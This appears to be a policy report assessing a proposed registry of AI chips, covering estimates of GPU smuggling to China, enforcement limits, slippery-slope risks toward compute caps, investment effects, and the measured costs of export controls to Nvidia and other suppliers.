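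A registry could reveal gaps like the one reported at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of roughly 50,000 does not prove diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators on 1 December that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had diverted none.

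With a registry, officials could have compared the two figures themselves. Instead, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and says it never received a formal warning.

### How large is the trade?

The lowest figures come from documented cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. It also found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These are minimums, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

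Two other estimates try to include the cases nobody has found. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), modelled two routes into China:

- In the first, 38 to 150 sellers in China each handle an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- In the second, one to ten cloud companies abroad each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send on 40 to 99 percent of them.

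Their computer model repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The model used a 75 percent chance that only the first route mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that the framework was wrong. The number of sellers is the best-supported input, since it matches press investigations and the pair's search of Chinese marketplaces. But some listings may be fake, and the largest deals probably never appear online.

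Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on sales inside China. For the first, it assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a middle value of 25 percent, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second borrows from the CNAS model, so the agreement between Epoch AI's study and CNAS's is weaker confirmation than it seems.

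| Source | Period | Chips or value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, university purchases | July 2025–January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million | Minimum |
| C4ADS, shipments | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | Minimum |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | About 280,000 chips | 110,000–751,000 |

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress put the price of an Nvidia H100 at about $25,000. At that price, the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate would have brought their vendors roughly $3.5 billion in revenue in 2024, or about 3 percent of the around $115 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in its fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI gives the CNAS model's 90 percent range as 20,000 to 800,000 chips, which would be worth $500 million to $20 billion.

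This calculation assumes that every diverted chip was an H100 and that its vendor received the full price. The true figure for 2024 was probably somewhat lower, because the CNAS model includes many older, cheaper A100s. Buyers in China paid more than the vendors received, and middlemen collected the difference. If resale prices were 1.5 to 2 times the original price, as Epoch AI suggests they can be, that difference was $1.75–3.5 billion before the middlemen's expenses.

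### Chinese developers

Chinese developers that rely on diverted chips would lose the most. Grunewald and Fist estimated that such chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch AI's central estimate is higher, roughly a third of all AI computing power in China by the end of 2025. Replacing diverted chips with domestic ones would be difficult. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained with Chinese chips.

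The loss to Chinese developers would build up slowly, because a registry cannot remove chips that are already in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in computing power equal to 480,000 H100s in 2025. If better records stopped half of a similar flow, they would go without the equivalent of 240,000 H100s a year.

Licensing policy could easily outweigh that loss. The January 2026 rule easing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China would allow up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalents, before counting future American sales, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so the allowance is nearly four times the loss in this example. But it is a ceiling, and Beijing can hold purchases well below it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that China can approve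 imports selectively or make buyers take domestic chips as well.

Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A registry of chip holders would not reveal who rents the chips, although BIS's November rule now requires a licence for some of these rentals. Large companies with foreign offices and lawyers would find renting easier than universities would, so better enforcement could widen the gap between China's biggest developers and everyone else. It could also give Huawei more customers than it can supply.

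Some of the losers would be buyers with ordinary civilian purposes. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University's People's Hospital that included a restricted Nvidia network switch. C4ADS notes that the university has indirect ties to the defence industry. A chip registry would probably not have covered this purchase, because the switch is not an AI chip.

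### Vendors and resellers

An American vendor does not lose the full value of the diverted chips, because it can sell some of them to other customers. Its yearly loss is roughly

lost revenue = D × s × (1 − q)

where D is the revenue from chips that are later diverted, s is the share of those sales that the registry stops, and q is the share of the stopped sales that the vendor replaces. With D at $3.5 billion and s at 30 percent, the vendor loses $1.05 billion if it finds no other buyers, but only $105 million if it replaces 90 percent of the sales. Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that American demand was strong enough for Nvidia to redirect sales from risky buyers in Asia. That would be harder in a slump, when the vendor would also miss the money more.

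The formula leaves out lawful orders from a customer that also diverts chips. When Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, it gave up all future sales to a company that had imported $4.6 billion of its hardware between 2022 and 2025. Even if all 50,000 unexplained GPUs went to China, the other 86,000 were where they should have been. Records for each chip could allow a narrower response, such as blocking one site until its owner explains the gap.

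Resellers that already screen their customers should gain. Grunewald and Fist argue that current law rewards ignorance, because an exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations. A distributor that asks who will end up owning the chips may lose the order to one that doesn't ask. If both had to name the next owner in a transfer report, the careless distributor would lose much of that advantage.

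Grunewald and Fist also drafted a reporting-only rule. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled chips in three months, to or from a foreign company or place, would have to report it to BIS by the end of the following month. The previous owner would file the report, listing each chip's serial number and new location. Grunewald and Fist expected only "a minor and manageable cost", since large sellers could automate the reports and small ones would have few to send.

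The threshold would exempt many small traders but also miss many small diversions. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found averaged $268,000, the price of about 11 H100s at $25,000 each. A company would have had to report only after moving around ten such shipments within three months.

Better records could also reduce the legal risk for a seller whose customer turns out to be a smuggler. In March 2026 federal prosecutors accused Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors did not name the company, but that an internal investigation was under way and Supermicro had received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Accurate transfer reports could help an honest seller defend itself and would make it harder for a dishonest one to claim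 ignorance.

### Honest buyers in transit countries

Most of the chips in Malaysia or Singapore may be where their owners say they are, but smuggling by others harms those owners too. Grunewald and Fist warned in 2025 that rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend its export ban to the countries that chips pass through. The November 2026 rule moved partly in that direction by requiring licences for advanced chips in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, so a local cloud company with a clean record now faces the same requirement as a shell company.

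Poor data can make a country look as if it is helping buyers evade export controls. Grunewald and Fist noted that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than its own AI industry seemed to need. But that figure was based on where customers were invoiced. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue, according to Nvidia's annual report. A register of the chips' physical locations would have cleared up the confusion, though it might have shifted suspicion to the places where the chips went.

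Honest buyers would still bear some costs from the registry itself, such as paperwork and occasional false alarms. To separate these from the costs of export controls, we can ask which would remain if the government repealed the controls but kept the registry. A Malaysian cloud company that files four half-hour reports a year would still spend about $240 on them, at $120 an hour. But a broker would regain its lost sales to Shenzhen, which would then be legal, and honest companies would regain the orders they lose while waiting for licences.

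The lost sales to Shenzhen are therefore a cost of the export controls, even though the registry made the controls effective. A government deciding whether to set up a registry should count both the cost of running it and the cost of the controls, but separately. Otherwise it would attribute the cost of the controls to a cheap registry, or underestimate that cost because nobody has been enforcing the controls.

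### How much would enforcement improve?

In its 2026 study, the most detailed assessment of location verification, CSET concluded that the checks would improve enforcement to a limited extent by producing leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs. It also found "significant shortcomings" that reduce the checks' net value, and judged that earlier discussion had given these too little attention.

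Whether higher costs deter a smuggler depends on the profit margin. Suppose a smuggler pays $25,000 for a chip and can sell it in China for 1.5 times as much. If officials seize one chip in three before delivery, the smuggler breaks even. If the chip sells for twice the purchase price, the smuggler breaks even when officials seize half. Fines and other expenses would lower these break-even seizure rates, but scarcity would raise them by increasing resale prices. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, which suggests that smugglers then saw little risk.

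A registry would find most diversions only after the chips had left. It could still help stop the next shipment, since one confirmed case can expose a buyer's earlier orders and its partners. But IAPS notes that location checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that stops responding may have been stolen, switched off or broken, so someone has to investigate.

False alarms could take up much of that effort. If 50 of 1,000 foreign sites divert chips, and a check flags 80 percent of those sites and 10 percent of the honest ones, investigators get 40 correct leads and 95 false ones. These rates are invented, but they show why a flag from even a fairly accurate check wouldn't prove diversion. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, so each would have 22 or 23 sites to investigate.

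Hiring more staff may improve enforcement as much as keeping better records. BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made $140 million from three reported cases. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the whole of BIS in fiscal year 2027, but IAPS judges that even this would not fully close the gap. IAPS also argues that checks that can be evaded are still worthwhile if they make evasion expensive enough and investigators follow up the results.

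CSET recommends that BIS begin by letting each responsible company choose its own method, then require the best methods after a trial period. This would limit the harm from a bad early choice and provide evidence that is now missing, such as how often honest holders trigger an alarm.

The political will to enforce the rules matters as well. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. Looser rules would also leave less smuggling to catch. Epoch AI observed that demand on China's grey market seemed to fall at first when the US lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025.

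### Could better records lead to looser rules?

If officials can tell honest buyers from smugglers, they have less reason to restrict both. Burga makes this argument for "conditional export controls", under which the limits on a chip depend on how easily officials can detect its misuse. Blanket bans have to cover every country that smugglers might use. Looser limits on chips whose misuse is easier to detect would also give vendors a commercial reason to make them.

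When Burga wrote, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga's detailed proposal would cut that limit to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, and keep the old limit only for chips with approved security features. An honest company there would be no better off than before if it bought 1,700 chips with these features, and worse off if it bought chips without them. Burga notes that a government could instead loosen the rules by keeping the existing limits for other chips and raising them for secure ones.

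The January 2025 rule that set this limit also offered something closer to this exchange. Operators of foreign data centres could apply to become approved buyers, known as National Validated End Users, if they could verify that their chips had not left the intended country, with timed signals listed as one possible method. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, so there is no record of whether verification would have brought these operators more chips.

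In 2016 BIS exempted some sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and major American cloud providers now advertise services that meet that standard. This suggests that companies will pay for security when it gives them easier access to foreign customers. Extending this to chips is an inference, and encryption is the stronger safeguard because it protects a file even after a thief has copied it, whereas a location record does not stop anyone from using a stolen chip.

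The Chip Security Act contains the same idea but makes no commitment to it. Under the June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026), Commerce could send Congress its report without recommending any relaxation of export controls.

Better tracking has not led to any broad relaxation of export controls so far. The H200 policy did loosen controls, but it relied on sales limits, customer checks and security plans rather than knowing where each chip was. IAPS argues that BIS has almost no leverage to enforce the security plans once the chips are in China. The November rule comes closest to offering looser controls in return for reporting, because it exempts reported shipments to qualifying American companies. This helps American cloud companies in Malaysia, while their Malaysian competitors still have to wait for licences.

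Congress has been moving towards tighter rules. The negotiated defence bill combines the Chip Security Act with two other bills that would limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If it passes, foreign buyers would face new tracking requirements with no guarantee of easier access to chips in return.

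## Does a registry make later restrictions more likely, and do firms react in advance?

A registry probably makes a compute cap more likely, because officials can't limit how many chips a company holds without knowing how many it has. It matters much less for bans on sales, which governments have imposed several times without a registry. Companies that expect new limits may delay investment or hurry to buy chips, but the largest companies' spending on AI data centres did not visibly slow after chip-tracking bills were introduced in Congress.

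### How records make a limit cheaper

Suppose a member of Congress proposes that no company may hold more than 200,000 AI chips without a permit. If there were no registry, officials would have to question vendors, trace resales and visit data centres, and they could still miss chips held by subsidiaries, so other members would dismiss the plan as impractical. If a registry had been running for five years, officials could sort its entries by owner in an afternoon. Opponents could no longer call the cap unenforceable and would have to argue that it is a bad idea.

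Eugene Volokh's 2003 law-review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. One law makes a second cheaper to carry out, and so more likely to pass, even if nobody changes their mind about whether the second is right.

Volokh's main example is gun registration. If guns are banned and police don't know where they are, police must search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will ignore the ban. If owners have registered, police need to search only the homes of those who haven't handed in their guns. Registration could also make those searches legal, because the US Constitution forbids searching every house but a judge might accept a registration entry as grounds for a warrant.

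Suppose, for example, that a city is voting on police street cameras. Twenty percent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want both cameras and face recognition. In each of the last two groups, three in ten voters think the cameras cost too much. Plain cameras then win 56 percent of the vote, while cameras with face recognition would get only 42 percent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, so all 60 percent who want it vote for it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about face recognition, which they oppose.

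With chips, the registry corresponds to the cameras and a compute cap to face recognition. Someone who only wants to catch smugglers might vote for a registry and end up with a cap as well.

### How well do chips fit the gun example?

Volokh suggests checking whether a new law gives the government information, tools, experience or legal powers that would make a later law easier to impose. A chip registry provides some of each, but probably less than gun registration does.

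Officials already know who the largest holders are. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so officials could start work on a cap aimed only at them without a registry, by writing to each company to ask what it holds. A registry would be more useful for tracking medium-sized holders, chips in shared buildings and companies that split their holdings among affiliates. It would also help officials check whether the five companies had answered truthfully.

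The Constitution also protects business premises less strongly than homes, so officials would gain less from showing a judge a chip registration than a gun registration. A government that wanted to cap new chip purchases could work through the few companies that sell the chips, using their sales records. Gun control has no equivalent, because millions of people already own guns and can sell them privately.

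Experience with the registry may matter more, because BIS staff who spend years matching transfer reports and following up false alarms would know how to run a cap. Volokh argues similarly that a small school voucher programme that works can persuade voters who doubted that the government could manage a large one. A registry that performed badly would have the opposite effect.

### What happened after other registers?

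Volokh writes that England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after registration, but that nobody can be sure registration helped cause this. The same problem affects every case below, because a government that wants a restriction may also be more likely to set up a register.

The United States has required owners to register machine guns since 1934. In 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning newly made machine guns but let them keep those already registered. The ban would have been hard to enforce without a record of which guns were old. A compute cap that spared existing chips might work in much the same way. But the ban came 52 years after registration began, and the same law forbade the federal government to build a general gun registry from dealers' records, a prohibition that is still in force.

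Canada's long-gun registry ended in 2012 without leading to a general confiscation of rifles and shotguns, and the government then destroyed most of the records. In 2020 a later government banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. It no longer had a list of who owned many of them, and more than five years later it was still trying to collect them. Canada's experience suggests that a government can pass a restriction without ownership records but may struggle to enforce it.

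Congress has never set a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions since the US reporting programme began. However, in 2022 it created a charge on methane from oil and gas sites and used the programme's reports to decide which sites would pay. In 2025 it postponed the charge until 2034. The US requirement that companies report their owners led to no new restriction, and the Treasury soon exempted domestic companies.

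These cases are too few, and too different from chips, to estimate how likely restrictions are. They suggest that restrictions do not follow automatically and may take decades, but that governments with useful records tend to use them.

### Supporters who want the later step

Some proponents of chip registries openly want them to lead to restrictions. In a report for Convergence Analysis, Cheng expected a registry to "lay the groundwork for future compute regulations", including compute caps and mandatory security features on chips. Cheng presented this as a benefit, along with less smuggling.

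Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go much further. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would stop AI training runs above an agreed size, and they include a global registry among its parts. The system has three supports:

- controls built into the hardware, such as a ceiling on the calculations a chip can perform;
- tracing of chips and their users, which includes the registry;
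- legal limits on chip production, sales and access.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to collapse without any one of them. They liken enforcement to tax collection, in which lawmakers define what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. A registry would help mainly with the auditing, because inspectors need a list of chips to compare with what they find.

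Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries could check that neither is conducting a banned training run. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips, which the rest of the method depends on, and then exclude sites that couldn't support a large run. The remaining data centres would keep records of what their chips did and show that the unaccounted-for hours were too few for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart chose to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

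In a November 2026 post, Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, applies this reasoning to the Chip Security Act. Rehman wants Commerce's optional record of exported chips to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

Companies may reasonably take such statements into account. Volokh quotes a gun-control leader who in 1976 described registration as a step towards banning handguns, and argues that it can be rational to distrust a small proposal from people who also want a much larger one. But Rehman and the pause researchers do not write US law, so their plans are better evidence of what a registry could be used for than of what Congress will do.

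Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. A chip could connect only after its licence was checked. The bill would restrict the use of chips, and the licensing agency could use a register to identify who needed to apply.

But Foster's interest in such a lock predates any registry. A bill he planned in 2025 would have stopped chips from starting up without proper licensing under export controls, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. Reuters reported that the bill would have given Commerce six months to write rules requiring location technology. The Chip Security Act would require tracking but not the lock. If that act passes and Foster's licensing bill follows, the tracking may have made licensing more practical, but it won't have prompted his proposal.

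### The case for political will

A registry can also be intended as a complete policy rather than a step toward restrictions. The Center for AI Safety presents the Chip Security Act only as a measure against diversion. On this view, restrictions come from political decisions, and a government determined to limit chips will do so with or without a registry.

US policy has often followed that pattern. The US began its broad controls on AI chips for China in 2022 without a registry. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule then sorted countries into tiers with different limits on computing power, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes China as shut out. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule for reasons other than a lack of records. The December 2026 defence bill combines chip tracking with a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months,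 as Faisal reports. Congress drafted the ban before the tracking had produced any data.

These are mostly limits on sales, though, and officials can enforce much of a sales ban through the vendors. To enforce a limit on holding or using chips, they need up-to-date information about chips already sold. US policy is moving toward such limits. The Institute for Security and Technology observed in February 2026 that restrictions on remote access shift controls from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing power accumulates and how people use it. Whether a government acts may therefore depend on political will, while the available records influence what kind of limit it chooses.

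### Why expected limits can delay investment

A registry can affect investment before any restrictions exist, because companies plan for the laws they expect. A finished data centre is hard to turn back into cash, so a company that builds now gives up the value of waiting to see what the law will be.

Suppose a company can build a $100 million cluster that would earn $130 million with no compute cap and $40 million with one, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a cap. Expected earnings are $112 million, so building now brings an expected profit of $12 million. The company could instead wait a year until Congress decides, and build only if there is no cap. If the delay reduces earnings by $10 million, waiting gives the company an 80 percent chance of a $20 million profit, or $16 million on average. It should therefore wait, even though building now would also be profitable on average.

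With these numbers, the company builds immediately if it thinks the chance of a cap is below about 14 percent. A registry would therefore delay the project if it raised the company's estimate from 10 to 20 percent, but not if the estimate rose only from 2 to 5 percent.

Waiting is unusually expensive in AI because chips become outdated quickly and rivals keep building. If the year's delay cost more than $15 million, this company would build immediately despite the 20 percent risk. It would also build immediately if it could resell the cluster for $90 million after a cap. But the resale price would fall if the cap made many companies sell at once.

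Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion tested the general theory in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016). They compared investment by listed American companies from 1987 to 2013 with an index of policy uncertainty based largely on newspaper articles. When the index doubled, companies' quarterly investment fell by about 8.7 percent of its average. The drop was larger for companies whose spending was harder to reverse, as the theory predicts.

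Policy uncertainty also rises in recessions, when companies would invest less anyway. To separate the effect of uncertainty from that of recessions, Gulen and Ion removed the part of American policy uncertainty that moved with Canada's, because the two economies share many shocks. The remaining uncertainty was still associated with lower investment. This makes it more likely that policy uncertainty itself reduces investment, although a general index can't show how much one chip bill would matter.

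### Did AI spending slow?

House members introduced their version of the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). Company accounts show no sign of a pause in capital spending afterwards. Alphabet's rose from $17.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025, the last full quarter before the bill, to $27.9 billion in the fourth. Combined capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose 69 percent, from about $175 billion in 2024 to about $295 billion in 2025. Early in 2026, the three companies forecast a total of roughly $490–520 billion for that year.

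These spending totals rule out a collapse but not a smaller effect. If uncertainty cut the three companies' 2025 spending by 8.7 percent, they would have spent about $323 billion without it, and the $28 billion difference would not be noticeable in such a boom. The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The bill was a weak threat to these companies because it dealt with exported chips, while much of their spending was inside the United States. Spending by cloud companies abroad would be a better test, especially if researchers could compare companies that expected tracking with those that didn't.

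Fear of a restriction can also increase purchases. In December 2012, after the Sandy Hook school shooting led to calls for new gun laws, the FBI ran about 2.8 million background checks, up from 1.9 million a year earlier. The checks were mostly on people buying guns or applying for permits. An AI company might likewise buy chips early if it expected a cap that spared existing chips, as the 1986 machine-gun law spared registered guns. High spending therefore doesn't prove that companies feel safe from future limits.

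### Can the law limit reuse?

A government could promise to use the records only for detecting diversion, to keep them confidential, or to end the registry on a fixed date. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does little of this. Huizenga's amendment sets no expiry date for Commerce's record of exported chips and does not limit its use to detecting diversion. It does apply the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which keep most company information from the public, with an exception for disclosures in the national interest. Those rules would not stop Congress from using the record to enforce a new limit.

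The amendment avoids requiring kill switches or geofencing without forbidding them. Its clause on chips inside the United States is worded similarly but offers more protection in practice. The Act's security requirements apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so using them to cap domestic holdings would take another law.

Despite these clauses, Commerce could demand more later. It would have to assess stronger chip security mechanisms within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years. It could require them within two years of completing an assessment. If each assessment renews this power, as the wording suggests, the last deadline would fall about seven years after enactment. The assessments must cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which goes beyond checking their location. CSIS noted that the 2025 bill similarly left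 performance throttling for a later study.

This power also has limits. Commerce would have to examine costs, new security weaknesses and effects on performance, and prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The Secretary may require stronger mechanisms but doesn't have to, whereas the May 2025 version made this compulsory, as Rehman points out.

Most promises about reuse would bind officials but not a later Congress:

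| Commitment | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|
| An agency's promise or regulation | The agency writes a new one, without Congress |
| A purpose limit in law | Congress passes an ordinary law |
| Confidentiality in law | Congress adds an exception, or officials use an existing one |
| A sunset date | Congress renews the registry before or after it lapses |
| The clauses on kill switches and geofencing | Commerce may not need a new law, because they forbid nothing |
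| The clause on chips in the United States | Congress extends the duty to domestic chips |
| Deletion of old records | Officials have to collect the information again |

Passing an ordinary law still requires a majority in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. That is difficult in a divided Congress, but lawmakers could attach the change to an annual defence bill, as they have done with the tracking measures.

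Past promises and sunset dates have had mixed results. Volokh recounts that the US government introduced Social Security numbers with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers, then found many other uses for them. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. Congress let a ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire on its sunset date in 2004, but in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to lapse.

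Constitutional protection is harder to remove. Volokh argues that a right to own guns could make registration more acceptable, because owners would worry less about confiscation. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 2008, but by five votes to four, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* warns that a later court might overrule the decision. Companies have no comparable right to unlimited computing power. The Constitution requires the government to compensate them if it takes their chips, but this is much weaker protection against limits on future purchases or use.

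Technical choices may therefore protect companies better than promises. In the camera example, Volokh suggests that a city could buy equipment that doesn't work with face recognition. A chip registry could store regions instead of addresses, delete entries after a few years, or leave detailed records with holders until officials have evidence of diversion. A later government that wanted a cap would then have to pay for much of the data collection itself. But investigators would have less information when a chip went missing.

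Congress could also give companies something in return when it creates the record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests relaxing an old control when adding a new one, so that neither side looks like the clear winner. For chips, the same law could raise the number of tracked chips that a foreign company may import without a licence. The June text does not do this.

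## What would restrictions built on the registry cost?

No government has put a compute cap on organisations into effect, so nobody knows what one would cost. The measured losses from chip restrictions come from export controls. Nvidia estimates that one of these controls cost it about $10.5 billion in sales in less than four months. Only part of such a loss would count as a cost of the registry, because the government might have imposed the same rule without one.

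### Whom each restriction would bind

Tighter export limits restrict American vendors and their foreign customers. The defence bill before Congress would ban Blackwell sales to China. It would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Shepardson and Freifeld. A registry would show officials which data centres might offer such access, but not who uses the chips.

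According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), the Act, proposed in 2025, would require a company selling chips to any of about two dozen "countries of concern", including China, to offer them to American buyers first. The company would also have to certify that the sale should not create a backlog of American orders in the next 12 months. A register of deliveries would show what American buyers had received but not what they were waiting for, so officials would have to inspect order books too.

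The January 2025 rule that the Trump administration rescinded came closest to a compute cap. It would have limited how many advanced chips could go to about 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. Officials could have used a location registry to check how close each country was to its limit, counting chips that arrived through resale.

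A bill that Representative Bill Foster plans for 2027 would require licences to operate chips. Such a requirement would apply to chip holders, including American companies that never export. Officials would match each licence to serial numbers in the registry and look for chips running without a licence. Much of the cost could come from chips sitting idle while companies wait for licences. If 7 million chips, each costing $35,000 and used for four years, sat idle for four weeks, the delay would waste about $4.7 billion. Companies could avoid most of that cost by applying before their chips arrived, if the agency worked quickly enough.

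A compute cap would constrain the largest cloud companies and AI developers. Officials would add up the chips registered to each company and its affiliates. Suppose the cap is 200,000 chips and a company has 300,000. If it sells the extra 100,000 for 80 percent of the $3.5 billion it paid for them, it loses $700 million. Most of that is a transfer to the buyers, who get the chips at a discount. The loss to the economy is the value of any work that one company could do with 300,000 chips but several smaller holders could not. That value could be close to nothing or very large.

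An international halt to large training runs would require governments to stop their own developers. A national registry could supply the first list of chips, but a rival government would want to check it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras to make sure none leave. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

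Another method would limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links within the group but a very slow link to the outside. They can still run models that answer users' questions, but they can't be used efficiently in a large training run. Existing chips would keep much of their value, because companies could still sell access to the models they already have. The main loss would be the better models that would otherwise have been trained, and it would grow the longer the halt lasted. Most of the verification methods also need years of research before anyone can use them.

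### Nvidia's H20 loss

When the US restricted H20 exports on 9 April 2025, Nvidia could not easily sell its stock elsewhere, because it had designed the chip mainly for China. The following week it announced a $5.5 billion charge for unsold chips, purchase commitments and related reserves (Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The final charge was about $1 billion smaller (NVIDIA, 2025), and Nvidia reversed a small part of it in the next quarter (NVIDIA, 2026, footnote).

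| H20 item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charge announced in April 2025 | $5.5 billion |
| Charge in the accounts for the quarter to 27 April | $4.5 billion |
| Part of the charge reversed in the next quarter | $0.18 billion |
| Sales that Nvidia could not ship in the April quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the July quarter | About $8 billion |

The $10.5 billion in lost sales was about 10 percent of what Nvidia would otherwise have sold in those two quarters. Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some chips twice, because the charge covers what Nvidia had paid or promised to pay for chips and parts, and the lost sales are what customers would have paid for the finished chips.

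Nvidia absorbed the loss easily. Its research and development spending rose from $4.0 billion in the April quarter to $4.3 billion in the July quarter, and reached $7.1 billion a year later.

### Losses at other American suppliers

Other companies found it harder to replace lost Chinese customers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its export-control lists. They compared how the shares of 156 suppliers moved around each announcement between 2010 and 2022 with what standard market models predicted. Over the next 20 days, the shares fell about 2.5 percent further than predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost $130 billion.

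Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry, which also exported to China but not to the listed customers. In the three years after a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment fell 6.6 percent relative to the comparison companies. Capital spending did not fall significantly.

Besides losing the banned sales, affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared resale to a listed company or further restrictions. They found no sign that suppliers made up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

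Chip records might reduce this excess caution. If a vendor could use transfer reports to show that its chips had stayed with a lawful customer, it would have less reason to drop that customer. The companies in the study had no such records, so this is an inference.

These results are only a rough guide to AI chips, because many of the suppliers made industrial machinery or other electronics, and most of the listings came before the AI boom. The $130 billion is a one-time change in what investors thought the companies were worth, including their profits far into the future, so it should not be added to Nvidia's lost sales for a year.

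### The newest figures

In the most recent figures, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

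China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, according to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. If China had provided the same share in the October 2026 quarter, with Nvidia's other sales unchanged, Nvidia's revenue would have been roughly $17 billion higher. The US controls probably cost Nvidia much less than that. Nvidia may not have had enough chips to fill the extra orders, and because the US now allows some H200 exports, some of the missing sales are due to China's own limits on purchases.

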